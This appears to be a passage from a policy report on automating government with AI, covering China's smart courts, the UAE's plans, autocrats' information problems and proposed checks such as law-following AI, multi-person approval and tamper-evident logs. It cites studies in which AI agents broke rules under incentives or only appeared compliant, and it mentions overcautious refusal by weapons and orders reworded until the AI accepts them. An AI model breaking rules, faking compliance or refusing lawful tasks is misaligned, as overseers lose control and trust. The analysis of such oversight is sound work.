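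China's courts already use software to narrow judges' discretion. According to Asia Times, the country's "smart courts" give judges an automated analysis of each case, similar past rulings and a recommended outcome. The Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide cases. Judges can therefore still disagree with the recommendation, but their superiors can easily see when they do. This monitoring could protect defendants from judges whom local officials have bribed, and it would also make it easy to find judges who are lenient with dissidents.

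Local governments are trying out AI for office work. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" built on a DeepSeek model to check documents and pass residents' requests to the right department. Human officials remain responsible for the results, so the system is closer to the American chatbots described earlier than to an automated state.

Officials have also shut down software that threatened them. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* described Zero Trust, an anti-corruption system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the Party's own investigators. The system cross-checked more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers, and could check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it was paid for. In trials covering about 1 percent of the country, it had caught 8,721 officials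 since 2012. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Several local governments then switched the system off.

The story comes largely from what the system's developers told one newspaper. It is plausible, though, because the officials whom Zero Trust investigated also controlled the databases it needed. The central leadership could presumably have forced them to keep using the system. But a ruler who punished every corrupt official might have nobody left to govern with, and may prefer to save the evidence for later use.

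### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, has announced bolder plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that will use AI to link laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent. Two months later the prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. The emirate of Abu Dhabi plans to automate all its government processes by 2027. These announcements are evidence of what the rulers want, but they provide little information about how well the systems work.

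Unlike China, the UAE has formal veto players at the top. Important federal decisions need the votes of five of the seven rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so either of these two can block a decision. The Federal National Council, a consultative assembly, can comment on bills but not stop them. AI that drafts laws faster leaves the two rulers' vetoes intact. It mainly takes work from lawyers and advisers, who could never block a law but could delay one or point out its faults.

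Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, whom the government can deport, so many of the country's workers had little political leverage to lose to AI. Its largest AI projects create a new dependence on American companies and on advanced chips that need American export licences. If AI ran most of the administration, officials in Washington would have more influence over the state than the clerks it replaced had. China has its own developers and is less exposed, though it also struggles to get the best chips.

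### Why subordinates hide bad news

Rulers who punish disloyalty tend to lose touch with what is happening. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialisation campaign of 1958 to 1962, local officials falsely reported enormous harvests. The state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao removed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet.

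Egorov and Sonin model this as a cycle. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes if he falls, so he values loyalty even more and competence even less. His decisions get worse, and better-informed subordinates can't stop the bad ones. China's current campaign seems to produce a milder form of this problem. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials face punishment for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they document everything and report "the numbers the superiors want".

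AI can't correct these numbers just by reading more of them. If a hundred counties each overstate their harvest by 20 percent, the total will be 20 percent too high even if a system adds up the reports perfectly. The system needs a source that the counties don't control, such as satellite data. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time lights, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. A country that grew by 3 percent would report about 4 percent.

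An obedient AI that counted the grain itself could also report a disastrous harvest, since the threat of Peng's fate wouldn't deter it. AI could therefore solve much of the information problem for roads, crops and factory output, provided the ruler wants accurate figures and local officials can't switch the system off.

AI will probably do much less to help a ruler learn what people think of him. People who know that software reads their messages stop writing what they believe. The system then learns from flattery, and its confident reports of public support may be worse for the ruler than having no reports. The same applies to generals, whose loyalty matters most. A real plotter will be more careful about what he writes than a loyal officer who grumbles, so the ruler may purge the loyal officer. AI seems more likely to worsen than to solve the problem of judging loyalty, which is the problem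 most important to the ruler's survival.

### A prediction for closed autocracies

Over the next decade, obedient AI will probably let rulers of closed autocracies depend on fewer people, but not do without their inner circle. Police officers and local officials are likely to lose influence, and the people who run security and data systems are likely to gain it. Rulers will probably divide control of those systems between rival agencies, even where a single agency would be cheaper, and dismiss the heads of these agencies more often than other officials of the same rank. Official growth figures will probably move closer to satellite estimates.

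The prediction would fail if rulers of heavily automated autocracies left one agency in charge of security AI for many years and rarely replaced its leaders, because that would suggest the rulers had little to fear from the operators. It would also fail if local officials kept their influence, for example by continuing to switch off systems that exposed them. The part about information would be wrong if the gap between official growth figures and estimates from satellite data did not narrow.

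Counting coups would be a poor test because coups are too rare. Suppose 20 closed autocracies automate heavily, and insiders would normally overthrow 3 percent of such rulers each year. That would mean an average of six coups in a decade. Even if AI had no effect, there would be about a 15 percent chance of seeing three or fewer. Dismissals would be a better test because they are more frequent, and even secretive governments have to announce many of them.

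## Which checks to keep and how to build them into government AI

Dictators complain about officials who stall, but some of the strongest critics of friction in American government are scholars who want the government to protect people better.

### The case against friction

Francis Fukuyama calls the American system a *vetocracy*, in which so many people can block a decision that the government struggles to make any. His essay *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013) describes how, in the 1970s, the port of Oakland tried to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. Several federal agencies and their Californian counterparts had to approve the plan, and opponents went to court over one proposal after another for disposing of the toxic mud. The port got its final plan in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate. In *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation* (2022), Fukuyama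 blames vetocracy for the failure of environmental legislation.

Friction often protects whoever benefits from the present rules. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) describes how Republicans in Congress tried to weaken regulation by adding procedure, such as oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules. Bagley reasons that if more procedure helps companies fight off regulation, less should help workers, consumers and the environment. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein have since taken up his argument.

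Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how American regulators took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. They had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble, while people went on breathing air that the new limit would have made cleaner. Extra steps also harm public services, since an applicant for a disability pension gains nothing if five officials have to sign the form.

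Supporters of a *unitary executive* object to officials acting as a check on the president. They argue that the US Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if officials carry out the president's policies. In their view, an unelected official who stalls a lawful order because she dislikes it is overruling the result of an election. Caputo sees a similar concern in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the public can more easily tell whom to blame when responsibility is concentrated in the president.

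### Telling useful friction from waste

Fukuyama and Bagley both want officials who do more than obey. Fukuyama complains that American courts and legislators have taken over decisions that belong to administrators, and he wants agencies to have more autonomy. Bagley points out that an agency with fewer procedures would still face Congress and the president, and he sees the bureaucracy itself as a way for the public's different wishes to reach the government. Both arguments rely on independent officials, and obedient AI would remove them.

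The unitary-executive argument is stronger against officials who resist lawful policies, but it doesn't cover illegal orders, because the president's authority comes from the same constitution that lets Congress forbid political audits. The argument also assumes that voters can find out what the president ordered, so anyone who accepts it should want good records of the instructions given to government AI.

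A useful test for any procedural requirement is whether it makes an abuse of power harder to commit or hide. If the tax authority has to tell a donor why it chose to audit her, a political motive is harder to hide. Requiring a fifth signature on every pension form does neither. In the air-quality case, publishing a draft rule passes the test because outsiders could notice if the government had written it to ruin one company, but making officials respond to thousands of near-identical comments adds little protection.

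Almost any delay passes this test slightly, because slowing a government down also slows any persecution. But a check is wasteful if a less burdensome one would protect people equally well. Bagley warns that administrative law built around fear of a bad president may do more harm than the president would. This is a good reason to concentrate checks on coercive powers such as policing, tax enforcement and detention, and to let AI speed up pension administration.

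### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-following AI* would replace part of what an auditor's conscience does. In the version that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, it would work as follows:

1. Developers train the system to refuse illegal orders, and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones.
2. Before an agency uses it in a sensitive role, testers give it a set of cases, and it must reach a minimum score.
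3. When it receives a doubtful order, it looks up the law and may predict how a court would rule. The prediction must ignore the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon, because neither would make the act legal.
4. If the order would probably be illegal, it refuses.

The proposal needs good tests, because models do not reliably follow rules by default. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), AI agents given neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated copying less than 5 percent of the time. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives and demands from managers each led to large compliance failures, even though the system prompt contained the rule. Stating the penalty could make compliance worse, because models could decide that breaking the rule was worth the penalty. General benchmark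 scores did not predict which models would comply, so a test for a tax authority would have to resemble tax work.

Agencies must also run the model that passed the test. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could require the government to use chips that run only certified agents. Whoever controls certification would then control the check.

A law-following system would probably refuse a plain order to audit everyone who donated to the opposition, but it could fail to recognise an order that selects the same people by postcode and tax deductions. Unless each refusal triggered a report to someone outside the agency, staff could also keep rewording the order until the system accepted it, as Peterson's model predicts for standardised checks. Some of the necessary law may not exist yet. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions that are harmless when people take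 them can do damage at AI's speed and scale. For example, a country might let an auditor open a file on a hunch but have no rule against software that opens forty thousand files on equally weak grounds.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law the system should follow. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If these also bound its AI, a president could get the audits approved by having a lawyer write a memo. If they didn't, the law requiring such AI might unconstitutionally limit the president's authority, a question that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open. If the AI instead followed predicted court rulings, a memo alone would not be enough, but many questions about executive power never reach a court.

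A system can also follow the law too strictly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could control private companies' AI. Few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI less than they deter human officials, which is the main reason to build compliance into government AI beforehand.

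### Approval by several people

A government can also build software that prepares a coercive action but can't carry it out until several named people approve. For autonomous weapons, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests combining such approvals with limits on where the weapons work and how much force one person can command.

*ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that AI agents use, includes a simple version of this rule, under which nobody may approve a document version they wrote. The server enforces the rule, so an author can't bypass it by tampering with the program on her own computer. But the design also has an "ungoverned" mode, in which one person can write and publish alone. An approval rule for audits would do little if the tax authority's director could switch it off like that.

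The approvers also need a decision they can realistically make. Reading forty thousand audit files at ten minutes each would take one person almost four years, so overworked approvers would soon agree to everything. Checking the rule that selects the files, along with figures on whom it selects, would take much less time.

The independence of the officials who must approve an order matters more than how many there are. Three officials who each approve it with probability 0.95 would let it through 86 percent of the time. Twelve loyal appointees, at 0.99 each, would let it through 89 percent of the time, while a single judge who approves with probability 0.3 would block it 70 percent of the time.

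Independent approvers are hard to find inside the American executive branch, because after *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the members of most commissions. GAO answers to Congress, but in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO can audit a decision, but Congress probably couldn't give it the power to approve one. Judges are the most secure option, and they already approve search warrants.

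### Logs and automatic reports

A useful log records who gave each instruction, what data the system consulted, which rule it applied and what it did. Logging only the final output is not enough to show that the system followed the rules. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI agents follow procedures, points out that an answer can look compliant even if the agent never checked that it had permission to open a file it used.

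Engineers can make a log hard to falsify by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the one before. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so an outside body that holds the latest code can detect the tampering. This doesn't help if someone gives the instruction by phone and nobody records it. The supplier may not be able to keep a copy either, because government contracts often require "zero data retention", which means the company stores nothing. Caputo would add a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and would require a new public procedure when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies.

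Someone still has to read the logs, and Forethought suggests that software could flag suspicious activity in them and report it automatically to a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises American intelligence surveillance. Lawfare asks whether AI could audit other government AI without revealing secrets. If it could, agencies would find it harder to refuse inspections on security grounds.

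Reports about groups of cases can reveal selective charging that isn't visible in a single file. In the earlier example of accurate but selective charges, opposition donors made up 4 percent of businesses but 80 percent of those charged, and a monthly report with those two percentages would expose the pattern. Producing it would require matching the cases to the donor register. That is a dangerous list to hold, so someone outside the tax authority should do the matching.

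A 1998 American law against political audits already places a similar duty on people. Any IRS employee who receives a forbidden request from the White House must report it to an inspector general. The duty would have to be extended to AI agents, since they are not employees. The report would also need another recipient, because presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and Lawfare lists mass firings of them among its recent concerns.

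### Court orders, expiry dates and AI for the other branches

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an injunction won't restrain an AI henchman if it can help its principal without getting the principal punished for contempt. A system could instead obey courts directly. The judge would sign an order electronically, and the system would verify the signature, pause the audits and send the court confirmation. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three randomly chosen judges hear disputes about the law such systems must follow, which would keep one judge from halting a national programme alone. The design fails if the executive can install a new version that ignores the court, so updates would need the consent of someone outside the executive.

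*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that governments' authority to let AI make decisions should expire unless renewed. In the earlier example, deadlock between veto players let the president keep AI deployed at 70. If the authority expired, the same deadlock would return policy to 20, and the president would have to bargain with Congress for anything more. But Congress would first have to pass a law setting the expiry date, and the president must not be able to renew the authority alone. American presidents renew national emergencies themselves, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than 45 years.

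Legislatures and courts also need their own AI to keep up with an automated executive, and some already use it. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a French model that helps parliament with amendments, and an American appeals judge who has used AI for second opinions on the meaning of words in statutes. By the end of 2024, a fifth of legislative staff in American states reported using AI. Schneier and Sanders warn that AI will weaken legislators if their offices mainly use it to write what party leaders want. AI also can't analyse records that the executive withholds, and several agencies have withheld records from GAO.

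### The donors' case in three regimes

The table applies each proposal to the order to audit opposition donors. In the closed autocracy, the targets are business owners close to the leader's rival.

| Check | Democracy | Competitive authoritarian regime | Closed autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Refuses an open order but may miss a disguised one | The government picks a model that doesn't refuse, or changes the law | The ruler decides what is lawful |
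| Approval by several people | A judge can stop the audits | Loyal appointees approve them | The ruler's appointees approve them |
| Logs | Courts and inquiries can demand them | They stay secret until the government changes | The ruler uses them to watch officials |
| Automatic reports | Opposition legislators see the pattern | The ruling party's committee ignores them | They go to the ruler |
| Compliance with court orders | The audits stop at once | A captured court issues no order | No court issues an order |
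| AI for other branches | Helps legislators and judges find the abuse | Helps a few independent judges and opposition members | The other branches don't oppose the ruler |

The results in the democracy column are optimistic because they assume independent courts and an opposition that can demand information. If a disciplined party controls the legislature and the courts, the results are closer to those in the middle column. Most of the proposals depend on someone outside the leader's control to enforce them, so they are least effective in the places where people most need them.

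*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of government AI systems, supports this conclusion. The most centralised systems in the comparison were IJOP, a Chinese policing platform used in Xinjiang, and Sfera, Moscow's facial-recognition system. Fewer institutions can veto or constrain the use of a centralised system, and leaders can more easily capture the bodies that oversee it. However, the comparison covers only a few systems, and the governments behind IJOP and Sfera had weakened their courts and legislatures long before they bought the software.

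Logs are a partial exception, because prosecutors may be able to use a record after an election even if nobody can use it today. In Hungary, officials kept scans of documents that their superiors had told them to shred. A tamper-evident log with a copy abroad could preserve evidence more reliably, but a government that expected to lose would have little reason to allow one. In a closed autocracy, complete logs may strengthen the ruler, who could use them to find the official who quietly dropped a case.

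### What was law by late 2026

In the United States, law-following AI and automatic compliance with court orders are still proposals. So is Forethought's idea of making agencies log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. Caputo counts 445 high-impact uses, about an eighth of the AI uses that agencies reported. But agencies can waive these requirements, national security systems are exempt, and a later memorandum could withdraw them. Only a Defense Department directive covers autonomous weapons, and Forethought notes that it could also be rescinded at any time.

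Congress's best opportunity to act is its annual defence bill. In July 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, called for robust safeguards in the final bill. By mid-October only the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Other American limits were contract terms, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

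The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. National law can exempt the police from the two-person rule, and the act doesn't cover military or national security uses. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

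Even when they apply, they may not help the donors. The act's preamble says that AI for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. German tax law is more useful. Since 2017 it has let tax offices use software to choose which cases to check, provided that officials also check a random sample, can select any case themselves and regularly review the system. A court could use the random sample to estimate fairly how often ordinary taxpayers underpay, and compare that with the donors' treatment. But the law also lets tax offices keep details of the software secret if publishing them could endanger fair and lawful taxation.

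### Would checks help foreign rivals?

A government that adds checks to its AI may fall behind one that doesn't. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly aligned and criticizes the US military for buying new technology slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues call harm to the state's capacity perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. Forethought accepts that some safeguards may slow adoption, and prioritizes those that reduce capability only slightly.

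Many of the checks wouldn't weaken the country in a contest with China, because they restrict acts such as auditing donors, which don't help defend it. Approval by several people can also be fast. American missile crews need two officers to launch, and they train to do it within minutes. That rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a president, who can order a launch alone. A check on a leader needs at least one person the leader can't command, and that person may take longer to agree.

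Speed and unity can also produce bad decisions. *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2024) examines periods when both American parties, Congress and the president largely agreed on foreign policy. Its cases include the internment of Japanese Americans, the Vietnam War and the response to the September 11 attacks. Friction might have exposed some of the mistakes earlier. But Deeks and Eichensehr chose these cases because they went badly, so they don't show how often quick agreement leads to disaster.

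The objection is strongest on the battlefield. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that an overcautious weapon might refuse to attack a lawful target and leave allied soldiers in danger. A country could reasonably require fewer approvals for missile defence than for arrests.

A general exemption for national security would be much riskier, because leaders often describe domestic opponents as foreign agents. Hungary's government defended its operation against Tisza as a response to Ukrainian espionage. The exemption should therefore depend on where the AI acts and against whom. An air-defence system could fire at an incoming missile without a judge's approval, but a tax authority would need approval to audit forty thousand citizens, even if the government called them spies.
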